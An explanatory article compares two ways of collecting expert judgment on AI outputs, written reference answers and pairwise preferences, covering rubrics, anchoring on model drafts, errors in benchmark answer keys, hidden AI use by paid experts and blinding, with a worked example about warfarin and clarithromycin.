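# Reference Answers and Pairwise Preferences: Two Ways to Collect Expert Judgment on AI Outputs

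## Asking an expert to write an answer or to choose between two

Companies that build AI language models, and some organisations deciding whether to use one, pay doctors, lawyers and other specialists to judge what the models write. They need experts because most professional questions have no answer key. A computer can check a sum or test whether a program works, but it has no comparable test for a reply to a worried patient, which can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out something the patient needed to know. Developers use the experts' judgments to train models, and evaluators use them to measure how good a model's answers are.

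A reference answer is an answer that an expert has written, or has checked and approved, as the standard for a given prompt. Papers also call it a gold response, or a demonstration if it is meant for training a model. A pairwise preference, also called a comparison or comparative judgment, is an expert's choice of the better of two outputs for the same prompt. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) treats the two as competing for the same budget. Written answers are slow and expensive to collect but show a model directly what to do, while comparisons may be easier to collect but offer less direct guidance.

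### One prompt, both ways

In an invented case, a woman tells a medical AI assistant that her 78-year-old mother takes warfarin and that the doctor has just prescribed clarithromycin for a chest infection. She asks whether the family should watch for anything. Warfarin slows clotting, and clarithromycin, an antibiotic, can strengthen that effect enough to cause serious bleeding. The mother therefore needs an early INR test, which shows how slowly her blood clots.

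A clinician who writes the reference answer sees the message, instructions about length and tone, and an empty box. The clinician has to recall or look up the interaction, judge how urgent it is, and explain it in words a family can act on. The result might be a 150-word answer that tells the family to ring the prescriber or the warfarin clinic that day, expect an INR test within a few days, look out for black stools, nosebleeds and unusual bruising, and avoid stopping either drug without advice.

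A clinician who gives a preference sees the same message with two outputs beneath it, in random order and without the models' names. Output A explains the interaction, lists the signs of bleeding and says that the mother's next routine blood test, a month away, will be soon enough. Output B says that people often take the two drugs together, that she needs no extra checks, and that rest and fluids will help. The clinician picks A. The record consists of the message, the two outputs and the choice.

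Some projects collect a little more than the choice itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let people say that two items were equally good or that they could not compare them, and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

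### Ratings and rubrics

Two other forms of judgment are very often used alongside these. An absolute rating is a score or a pass/fail verdict on a single output, judged on its own. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rate each output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. They first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because answering it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

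A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for checking an output. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric by four properties: its criteria are explicit, they have a clear relation to one another, each can be judged separately, and different judges can check them and reach the same result. Some papers, however, call a single overall score a "holistic rubric".

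Many rubrics start life as reference answers. The clinician's reply about warfarin might yield the following, with weights chosen for illustration:

| Criterion | Weight | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that clarithromycin can strengthen warfarin | +6 | met | not met |
| Calls for an INR test within days | +10 | not met | not met |
| Lists signs of bleeding | +4 | met | not met |
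| Tells the family that no early test is needed | −12 | present | present |
| Total, out of a possible 20 | | −2 | −12 |

The totals keep the clinician's order, A above B, and they also show that neither output is fit to send.

Language models now do much of this conversion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model turn each reference answer in medicine and science into 7 to 20 items, sorted into essential, important, optional and pitfall. The instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) call for three to six yes-or-no criteria and, where the decision affects safety, one checking that the output makes no dangerous recommendation. They also require the model to verify the reference answer's conclusions before copying them, a sensible precaution because an expert's mistake would otherwise become a criterion for grading every later output.

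A subtler problem is that the expert's answer is only one of several possible good answers. Another clinician might have told the woman to ask first whether a different antibiotic would do. That advice is equally sound but could lose ten points in the table above. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 5,620 real online consultations in China, addresses this by using the treating physician's reply only as a starting point. A model drafted criteria from the reply, with weights from −20 to +20, and physicians revised them in rounds until they had no more changes to request. They altered or removed criteria that fitted only the original reply.

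### What developers and auditors do with the results

The most direct use of reference answers is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce them. Given the woman's message, the training raises the probability of each successive word in the clinician's answer. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this method does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. The patient's safety depends on the phrase "within a few days", but nothing in the 150-word answer marks that phrase as more important than the rest.

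Preference tuning trains a model to make preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones. Developers can train directly on the recorded pairs, or they can first build a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. They can then train another model to produce outputs that score higher. The developer trains the reward model so that the gap between two outputs' scores predicts which one the expert chose. Under the usual formula, an output that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to set one, so they shifted the scale until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

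A judge model does a similar job, but it is a general language model prompted to grade or compare outputs in place of a person, and it needs no training on thousands of expert choices. A reference answer or a rubric can be included in its prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried several arrangements. In one, the judge compared an output with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 10. In another, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weighted results. In a third, it used the whole rubric to give a single score.

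An audit examines whether a model's outputs meet a standard, to inform a decision about its use. Auditors may use any of these forms, and some combine them. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, evaluated a tool that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. Twenty clinicians read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric for what the note should have contained. Because they chose first, the clinicians had concrete good and bad examples in view when they set the standard.

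### What each form can express

A reference answer contains facts that a person or a model can learn, such as the warfarin interaction in the clinician's reply. It is also a fixed standard against which anyone can compare the output of any model, including future ones. However, it does not show what other answers would be acceptable or how bad a given departure from it would be.

A preference only ranks the answers. The clinician's vote for A looks the same as a vote for an excellent answer over a good one, so a developer who sees only the votes cannot tell the two situations apart. A vote also leaves out the reasons for the choice. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which people compared two summaries of a post about wedding-dress shopping. One summary caught the gist but got a detail wrong, and the other was accurate but missed the point. Four people chose the first and three chose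 the second. The tally shows that the vote was close, but not that the voters were trading accuracy against coverage. That trade can matter a great deal in medicine. When Zhou and colleagues scored models against physicians, some of the strongest models met at least as many positive criteria as the physicians did but also triggered more of the negative ones. A single vote on each case would not have separated these two results.

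Experts who have to choose between two answers can also end up recording a preference when there is no real difference. One clinician who worked with Shah and colleagues complained that some cases felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring scheme.

However, preferences may capture things that experts find hard to put into words. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the case for comparison to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. They add that a lawyer may recognise persuasive force or good strategic judgment in a document without being able to list beforehand what produces it. A rubric can only reward what its writer thought of. They also remark that benchmark builders rarely justify their choice between rubrics and comparisons, which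 seems a fair complaint because the two methods collect such different information.

### Where the practice came from

The use of comparisons to train modern AI systems grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach behaviour that people could recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. A person can't demonstrate a backflip for a robot with many joints and an inhuman body, but almost anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like one. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each comparison, and the simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. The researchers also found that, in some domains, comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores.

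A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined the two kinds of feedback. The program had recordings of human play from the start, and people compared clips of its own play while it trained.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the same sequence to language. They first trained models to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then collected more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the summarizer to raise its score. People preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues then used the same method for general instructions and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked sets of four to nine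 outputs. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine outputs gives 36 of them. The contractors preferred the finished model's output to that of the largest model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time.

These results established the order that many developers still follow, with written answers first and comparisons after. They are weaker evidence on which form yields more per hour of an expert's time. The Reddit summaries were casual work, so beating them was a modest achievement, and Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford the fair test, which would have spent equal effort on high-quality written summaries. They expected, but did not show, that comparisons suit tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or time.

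The argument from recognition is also less certain when the judge is a doctor. Anyone can see a failed backflip, but a missing INR test is harder to spot, and a clinician who could not have written the warning may well not notice that a fluent output lacks it. The assumption that a specialist's own answer is the best possible one has weakened too. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 set of clinical tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 and doctors' written responses scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians still came out ahead in the Chinese consultations.

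### Six clinicians and sixty hours

Suppose a team has two versions of a medical assistant, the one in use and a possible replacement, and 100 prompts like the question about warfarin. Six clinicians will give ten hours each. Assume writing a reference answer takes 30 minutes and comparing two answers takes 10.

In 60 hours, the clinicians can write 120 reference answers, 20 each. That covers every prompt once, with a second clinician also answering 20 of them so that the team can see how far two experts diverge. In the same time, the clinicians can make 360 comparisons, 60 each. Three clinicians judge the pair of outputs for each prompt, which takes 300 comparisons, and the remaining 60 are repeats, in which a clinician judges an earlier pair again without being told. One answer takes as long as three comparisons, so the team could also collect a mixture, such as 30 answers and 270 comparisons.

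Both times are assumptions, and real projects suggest how far off they could be. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two outputs. At two minutes a pair, the six clinicians could each judge all 100 pairs three times. But the lawyers compared three outputs per task with one another, so they had often read part of the next pair already. A new pair with a medical history attached would take longer. For writing, the closest figure comes from Shah and colleagues, whose clinicians spent 919 hours in total, including training, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. That time covered reading the case and the competing notes as well as writing the criteria. By comparison, half an hour looks plausible for a clinician to write a full answer and check it against the literature, though a simple prompt would need much less.

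To evaluate the two versions of the assistant with the 120 answers, the team still needs more clinician time or a judge model to compare 200 outputs against them, but it can reuse the answers when a third version arrives. The 360 comparisons give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which clinicians prefer the new version's output, as soon as the last clinician finishes. That win rate applies only to these two versions, and the new one could win 65% of comparisons even if both wrongly advised the family to wait a month for the blood test.

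## Collecting reference answers from experts

The estimate of 120 reference answers in 60 hours included only writing time. A team also has to choose prompts, find the right specialists, have a second person check each answer and settle any disputes. If each review takes 10 minutes and one answer in four needs another 20 minutes to settle a dispute, the six clinicians would finish 80 references in the 60 hours, leaving 20 of the 100 prompts without one. They would spend 40 hours writing, about 13 reviewing and nearly 7 settling disputes.

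### From prompt to approved answer

Prompts should resemble the work the assistant will do. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) started from 15,079 candidate examples and kept 525. Each was built around a physician's conversation with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's chatbot for medical staff. Difficult examples are about 3.5 times as common in the final set as among the candidates, and in about a third of the final set the physician was deliberately trying to make the model fail. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but its average score doesn't estimate the model's performance in ordinary use. A team that wants to measure both should record how it chose each prompt and report scores separately for each selection method.

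Someone should also check that the prompt can be answered as it stands. The woman asking about warfarin does not give her mother's last INR result or say what other medicines her mother takes. A good answer is still possible, but the writer needs to know whether to ask for these details or give advice that holds whatever they are.

The next step is to match each task with an expert in its subject. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the paper for clinicians, OpenAI gave each task to a physician with experience in the relevant specialty or subspecialty. A warfarin task might go to a GP or a pharmacist from an anticoagulation clinic. Matching by country matters too, because guidelines and services differ.

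Writers need to know the intended reader, length and format before they start. Otherwise, differences in length can be mistaken for differences in knowledge. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses about three points. The clinician's 150-word answer on warfarin is roughly 900 characters, well below that threshold.

Experts should write their answers without seeing one another's. Before reading an answer, the reviewer should write down the two or three points it must contain, because a colleague's finished text can sway a reader as much as a machine's can. If the writer and the reviewer cannot agree, a third expert decides.

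*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for that last step. Two teams of experts corrected each faulty item separately, and a further group of experts then chose or combined the corrections, changing as little as possible. Where the evidence did not settle the matter, the researchers kept the item, marked it as uncertain, and noted the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Requiring a panel to approve an answer for every prompt will hide those cases.

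The finished record should hold more than the answer. For the warfarin message it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer | The clinician's 150 words |
| Must include | An INR test within days; a call to the prescriber or warfarin clinic |
| Acceptable alternative | Asking about a different antibiotic, if the answer also covers what to do should she take this one |
| Unacceptable | Waiting for the routine test; stopping warfarin without advice |
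| Sources | The interaction guidance consulted, with its date |
| People | Writer, reviewer, and what they disagreed about |
| AI use | None, or what tool and at which step |

Filling in the third row takes a minute or two and prevents much of the trouble later, when someone grades a sound but different answer against this reference answer.

### From scratch or from a draft

What experts see before they write affects the reference answers more than any other design choice. A model can produce a fluent draft in seconds for the expert to correct. The draft may mention something the expert would have forgotten, and it keeps the format consistent. It also lets experts, whose time is expensive, check instead of type.

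The objection is anchoring, in which a draft, label or example seen first influences a later judgment. A clinician writing from scratch has to ask what this woman needs to know. Correcting a draft tends to replace that with the easier, narrower question of whether anything in the text is wrong. If the draft were Output A, which leaves the INR test until next month, an editor could improve its list of bleeding signs and approve the rest without questioning the test date.

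The clearest measurements come from radiology and concern labels rather than prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect may differ in size in practice, since a real product that erred this often would not stay in use for long, but expertise clearly did not remove it.

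*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without advice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring in crowdworkers who received a language model's suggestions during a subjective labelling task, but leaves open whether specialists would resist it better.

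The evidence is thinner for whole passages of text, and the best of it comes from scientific writing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Majumder and Lee (2025) ran a randomised trial in which people with relevant expertise edited abstracts for a simulated conference. When the editors did not know who had written an abstract, they changed the AI-generated ones less than the human-written ones, often because they found the AI-generated ones more readable. Making fewer changes does not alone show that the editors made a mistake, since a clearer text may need less work.

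*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares edited abstracts that began as AI drafts with edited abstracts that began as human drafts. After editing, the two groups still differed in agency, structure and coherence by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations of the paired differences. Editing narrowed the original gaps, but more than half of each remained.

Editors do catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that is not there. The missing INR test was an omission of this kind, which suggests that editing works worst on the errors that matter most in advice to patients.

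The time saved may also be smaller than it feels. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts, which were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

No controlled trial among these compared the errors in medical reference answers that experts wrote from scratch with the errors in those they produced by correcting a model's draft. Still, the evidence is strong enough to recommend different methods for testing and training models. Experts should write references for testing from scratch, because a reference that began as one model's draft will partly measure resemblance to that model. Corrected drafts are easier to defend for training, especially where the drafts are better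 than what experts write unaided.

As a compromise, an expert can spend five minutes listing what the answer must and must not contain before opening the draft, or write first and get comments from a model afterwards. *AnchoredAI* (2025) tested a tool that attaches AI comments to particular passages of a writer's own text. The tool's users pasted in fewer words and changed less of the document than people using an ordinary chat window, and they felt more strongly that the work was theirs. The quality of the revisions was similar in both groups.

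A team that uses drafts can measure how much they anchor its experts, with little extra work, by planting errors in some of them. If each of the six clinicians edits five drafts that are known to omit critical safety advice, the team can check 30 edited answers for the missing advice. If nine of the 30 still lack it, the other edited answers are too unreliable to use as a safety standard.

### Showing the machine's work last

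Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, took the idea of writing first further. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from business school cases, with the instructor's solution as the reference answer. Their software turned each solution into a checklist, and a judge model graded answers against it. To test this machinery, they put three annotators with training in case grading through seven steps, a procedure they call staged unblinding:

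1. Decide whether the question and the instructor's solution are usable.
2. Write a checklist of at least three criteria, before seeing the model's answer or any automated output.
3. Read the model's answer and grade it against that checklist.
4. See the automated checklist and say whether it is acceptable.
5. Do the same for the automated grade.
6. Compare the two checklists.
7. Compare the two scores.

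All three annotators completed the same ten assignments. At step 3, while still working blind, their scores correlated only moderately with the automated ones (0.54, where 1 would mean the same ranking). The human and automated scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time. Two annotators' scores were that close only slightly more often, 46.7% of the time, and on one answer the annotators' scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

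When the experts saw the automated work, however, they rated all of the checklists and 96% of the grades acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases, they preferred the automated score to their own or judged the two equivalent.

Perhaps the annotators recognised that the checklist was more careful than theirs, or perhaps they were swayed by how finished and orderly it looked. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and it covered only ten assignments. But the order of the steps was useful, because if the annotators had only reviewed the automated grades, the team would have seen a 96% approval rate and no sign that the underlying agreement was much looser. The annotators could read the instructor's solution throughout, so they were independent of the automated grading but not of the reference.

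Shah and colleagues' clinicians worked in the opposite order, comparing outputs before writing a rubric. This risks tying the standard to the errors of those particular models. For reference answers, the six clinicians could combine the two orders by writing an answer, locking it, then reading the two assistants' outputs and amending their answer in a second version. The first version records what the expert knew unaided, and the difference between the versions shows what the expert added or dropped after reading the outputs.

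### When the model outscores the doctor

All this assumes that an expert's answer is worth protecting from a model's influence. Two OpenAI benchmarks have put that in doubt.

For HealthBench, released in 2025, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to create 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria. It also had doctors write answers alone or edit answers from its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors improved the outputs of September 2024 models by editing them, while answers doctors wrote alone scored lowest. With April 2025 models, editing no longer helped. DHInsights, a trade outlet, says the later human responses were no longer significantly better than the models'.

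The score may have stayed flat after editing because the models had become so good that doctors had nothing to add, or because doctors anchored on the longer, more polished drafts and left the remaining faults alone. Planting errors in the drafts would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Doctors can also have the opposite problem, failing to benefit from a good model because they disregard its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

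HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, gave doctors better conditions. They had unlimited time, web access and questions in their own specialty, though no AI tools. They still lost by the margin already mentioned, 43.7 to 59.0. That winning score came from GPT-5.4 running in the ChatGPT for Clinicians workspace, and without the workspace the same model scored 48.1. The scores by type of task, as OpenMFM gives them, are more informative than the totals:

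| Task | Share of benchmark | GPT-5.4 in the workspace | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 48.8% | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 27.0% | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 14.9% | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

Writing and documentation make up about a quarter of the tasks but contribute about 8.6 of the 15.3 points by which the workspace version beats the doctors. On those tasks, the same model without the workspace barely beats the doctors. The workspace includes a clinical search function, but extra medical information is unlikely to explain the gap, because the workspace makes almost no difference to advice on care. Much of the gap probably comes from knowing what a complete document of the expected kind contains. The Decoder also considers it unclear how much of the workspace's advantage comes from the clinical setup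 and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

The rubric matters just as much. A busy doctor might answer the warfarin message with "Ring the warfarin clinic today. She needs an INR test within three days." That reply would probably keep the mother safe, but it earns only 10 of the 20 points in the scoring table. To earn the other 10, an answer must also explain the interaction and list the signs of bleeding. Doctors rarely write chat-style replies to medical questions, as OpenAI acknowledged about the first HealthBench, and in a clinic they can leave things out because the patient can ask.

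The scores could be biased for or against OpenAI's models. The physicians who wrote the rubrics had been using OpenAI's own tool in the same conversations, and its answers may have shaped their idea of a complete reply. But OpenAI also selected tasks that its own models found hard, which should lower those models' scores. The grading is imperfect too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, with 6,200 physician grades and reported a macro-F1 of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Completeness seems especially hard to grade automatically. The judge models tested in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) did little better than chance at distinguishing answers that clinicians found complete from those they found incomplete.

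None of this accounts for the eight points by which doctors trailed the model on patient care. On difficult cases from doctors' routine use, the two were statistically tied. A doctor's first unaided reply should not automatically become the standard. Clinicians need to know the format, see a worked example on another topic, and have a reviewer check for omissions. Their scores would then better reflect their medical judgment, because unfamiliarity with this kind of writing would matter less.

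### Errors in the finished references

Expert references can also be wrong. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the chemistry and biology questions and concluded that published literature contradicts the answers to about 29% of them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that the benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

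The selection method probably raised the error rate. The organisers wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and models are likely to be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. In a later revision of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's makers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), put the error rate at 18% in their own check, or 25% under a stricter count of expert disagreement.

Zhai and colleagues then reviewed the whole set. They passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions may have changed only the question or the worked explanation, so the share of original answers that were right may be higher than the quarter of items that passed unchanged. After the review, the scores of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer had been faulty. Some of that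 gain may come from the method, because the team looked for faults partly by checking where models disagreed with the answer key. However, human experts made the final decisions, and it is hard to see how else a team could search 2,500 specialist questions.

Translation researchers have been checking their references for longer than researchers in most other fields. At WMT, an annual translation competition, professional annotators mark errors in both the human reference translation and the machine outputs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error.

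The researchers also deliberately introduced errors into references to see whether automatic scoring methods could detect them. All the methods did worst when one name was swapped for another, such as when a painting was attributed to the wrong artist. These swaps changed which system ranked higher in up to 8 of the 36 possible pairings of nine translation systems. In medicine, a similar error would be naming the wrong antibiotic in an otherwise perfect reference paragraph. A reviewer can guard against this by checking names, doses and dates separately from the prose.

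### Experts who use AI without saying so

Experts who are paid per answer have an incentive to let a chatbot write their answers. The American Medical Association found in 2026 that 72% of US doctors use AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier, so a ban on AI tools now goes against many experts' usual habits. It is not known how often paid experts break such bans. When one does, the team mistakes a model's answer for an independent standard, and the model that wrote it will score well when graded against it.

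Reading the answers closely is a poor way to find out whether a model wrote them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals judged ten replies to patients from doctors and ten from GPT-3.5. They correctly identified 73% of GPT-3.5's replies but only 50% of the doctors'. If 10 of 100 submitted references secretly came from a model, readers with that accuracy would flag about 7 of those 10, along with 45 genuine ones. Answers from newer models are unlikely to be easier to detect.

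Evidence about how the expert worked is more useful. A document's edit history shows whether the text was written sentence by sentence or pasted in all at once. A five-minute call about a randomly chosen answer shows whether the expert can defend it. The team can also generate several answers to the same prompt with popular models and look for wording they share with the expert's answer. Shared wording proves nothing by itself, because two correct answers about warfarin will overlap. It may be wiser to permit AI at a stated step, such as checking a completed answer, and require experts to declare it, since they then have less to hide.

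Openly mixing expert and model writing is legitimate for some purposes. *ClinAlign* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a question, its rubric, a model's draft and a clinician's ideal answer, told it to write a new reply without copying sentences, and used the results as training targets. Such text may be excellent for training, but it is no longer a clinician's answer, and anyone who later uses it as an expert standard needs to know that.

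### How one reference sways the people who grade with it

A correct, honestly written reference can still distort grading. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, used 100 machine translations from Chinese into English and four professional reference translations of each sentence. Twenty English speakers, in four groups of five, rated from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed. Each group saw a different reference. Another five people, who knew Chinese, judged the same machine translations against the original.

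Identical outputs received average scores of 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74, depending on which reference the graders used. Graders gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average of 3.4 when their reference contained "beyond your control", and between 2.0 and 2.8 when it expressed the idea as a lack of choice.

Part of the spread in those averages may come from the graders, since one group of five can happen to be stricter than another. The researchers therefore also compared how closely pairs of graders agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs who shared a reference scored 0.197 and pairs who did not scored 0.163. The difference is statistically reliable but small. The researchers had deliberately picked sentences whose references differed in how closely they resembled the machine output, which would make any bias easier to see.

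Later work did not settle whether this bias exists. *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) tested for it again, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) counts that result as evidence against the bias and a 2018 study as evidence for it. The effect is plausible and has some support, but its usual size is unknown. Medical answers might be more affected than single sentences, because two good clinicians can differ in what they recommend as well as in how they word it.

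Fomicheva and Specia advised graders to compare a translation with the original text instead of a reference. Similarly, graders here could read the patient's message and form a view of the output before they open the reference. For the 20 prompts on which two clinicians wrote answers, half the graders could use one reference and half the other. If the assistants' scores differ noticeably between the two groups, one reference per prompt is too few. A reference can influence judge models in a similar way.

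### Warning signs

Anyone inspecting a set of reference answers, whether their own or one they have bought, should look more closely if they find any of these:

- References share a model's phrasing, headings or order of points, and that same model scores unusually well on those prompts.
- Experts who edited drafts corrected wording but almost never added a missing point.
- Planted errors came back untouched, or nobody planted any.
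- Long, polished answers arrived in a few minutes, or in a single paste.
- One reviewer approved everything.
- Not one prompt out of a hundred has an acceptable alternative, a recorded disagreement or an "uncertain" label. Real panels are not that harmonious.
- The sources do not support the claims, or they predate the current guideline.
- Several strong models agree with one another and contradict the reference. They may all be wrong, but a fresh specialist should look before anyone counts it against them.
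- A competent doctor's own answer does badly against the rubric. The doctor may have missed something, or the rubric may reward one colleague's habits.
- The ranking of two systems reverses when graders switch to another expert's reference.

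## Collecting pairwise preferences from experts

An expert who chooses between two outputs writes little or nothing, so many of the problems with reference answers do not arise. The difficulties are in setting up the comparison, because a team has to decide which outputs to pair, how to hide their sources, and which verdicts to allow. The team with six clinicians has to make all of these decisions for its 360 comparisons. OpenAI made them on a far larger scale for GDPval, a test of how well models do professional work.

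### How GDPval works

Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, built the tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the deliverable a professional produced in response, such as a document or spreadsheet. OpenAI published 220 of them.

To score a model, the researchers ran it three times on each of the 220 tasks. Three specialists in the occupation then compared each result with the professional's deliverable, without labels showing which was which. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. Graders could declare a tie, and they had to explain their choices in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

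The professional's deliverable is a reference answer, but graders here compare it with the model's work instead of treating it as the standard. If it contains an error, they can prefer the model's version. The clinicians could also include some of their own reference answers as a third option alongside the outputs of the two versions of the assistant.

GDPval's timings also give some support to the assumption that a clinician can make three comparisons in the time it takes to write one answer. Professionals reported that an average task took 404 minutes, about 3.7 times the 109 minutes graders needed the first time they judged one.

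### Choosing which outputs to pair

In an evaluation, both versions of the assistant answer all 100 prompts, and the team should include every resulting pair of outputs. If the team left out pairs that looked too similar, the win rate would describe only the prompts on which the versions differ. The team can safely count word-for-word identical outputs as ties without showing them to anyone.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and GDPval accounts for this by running each task three times. In the clinicians' plan, each prompt gets three comparisons. The team can learn how much the clinicians disagree by showing all three the same pair of answers, or how much the assistants' answers vary by showing each clinician a pair from a fresh run. It could use the same pair for half of the prompts and fresh pairs for the rest to learn something about both.

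Developers who collect preferences for training have more freedom, because they can choose pairs based on what a model will learn from them. If one output is sound and the other is gibberish, every clinician makes the same choice and the model learns almost nothing new. If the outputs differ only in a synonym, the choice is close to random. The most useful pairs differ in something that a specialist would notice and a less careful reader might miss, such as the date of the INR test.

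Developers can also build such pairs deliberately. Yang and colleagues used different prompts to make one model produce legal work at three levels of quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had judged that differences made this way resembled those in junior lawyers' real work. Because each pair has an intended winner, developers can also use a few of them to check whether graders are paying attention. However, the pairs contain only the kinds of fault that the developers thought to introduce.

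High agreement among graders may mean that the pairs were easy. GDPval's specialists agreed about 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. They agreed more often on weaker models, such as GPT-4o, which beat the professional in only 12.5% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, if two graders each picked the professional at random 87.5% of the time, without looking at the work, they would agree on 78% of pairs.

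### Hiding the source and shuffling the sides

Graders who know where an output came from may judge its source along with its content. The team should remove names, logos and revealing filenames, and no clinician should judge a comparison that includes their own answer.

Removing labels may not hide which model produced an output. Patwardhan and colleagues cleaned the filenames but admit that graders may still have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes, Claude's often used the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers left these traces in because they did not want to alter the work. That is reasonable for phrasing, which is part of what a client would receive, but harder to defend for a model's name, which they could have replaced with a neutral word without changing the substance.

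After their last comparison, the clinicians can test the blinding by guessing which output in each pair came from the version they already use. Over 20 pairs, someone who can't tell would get about 10 right. If most of the clinicians get 17 or more, the win rate may partly reflect loyalty to the familiar version or enthusiasm for the new one.

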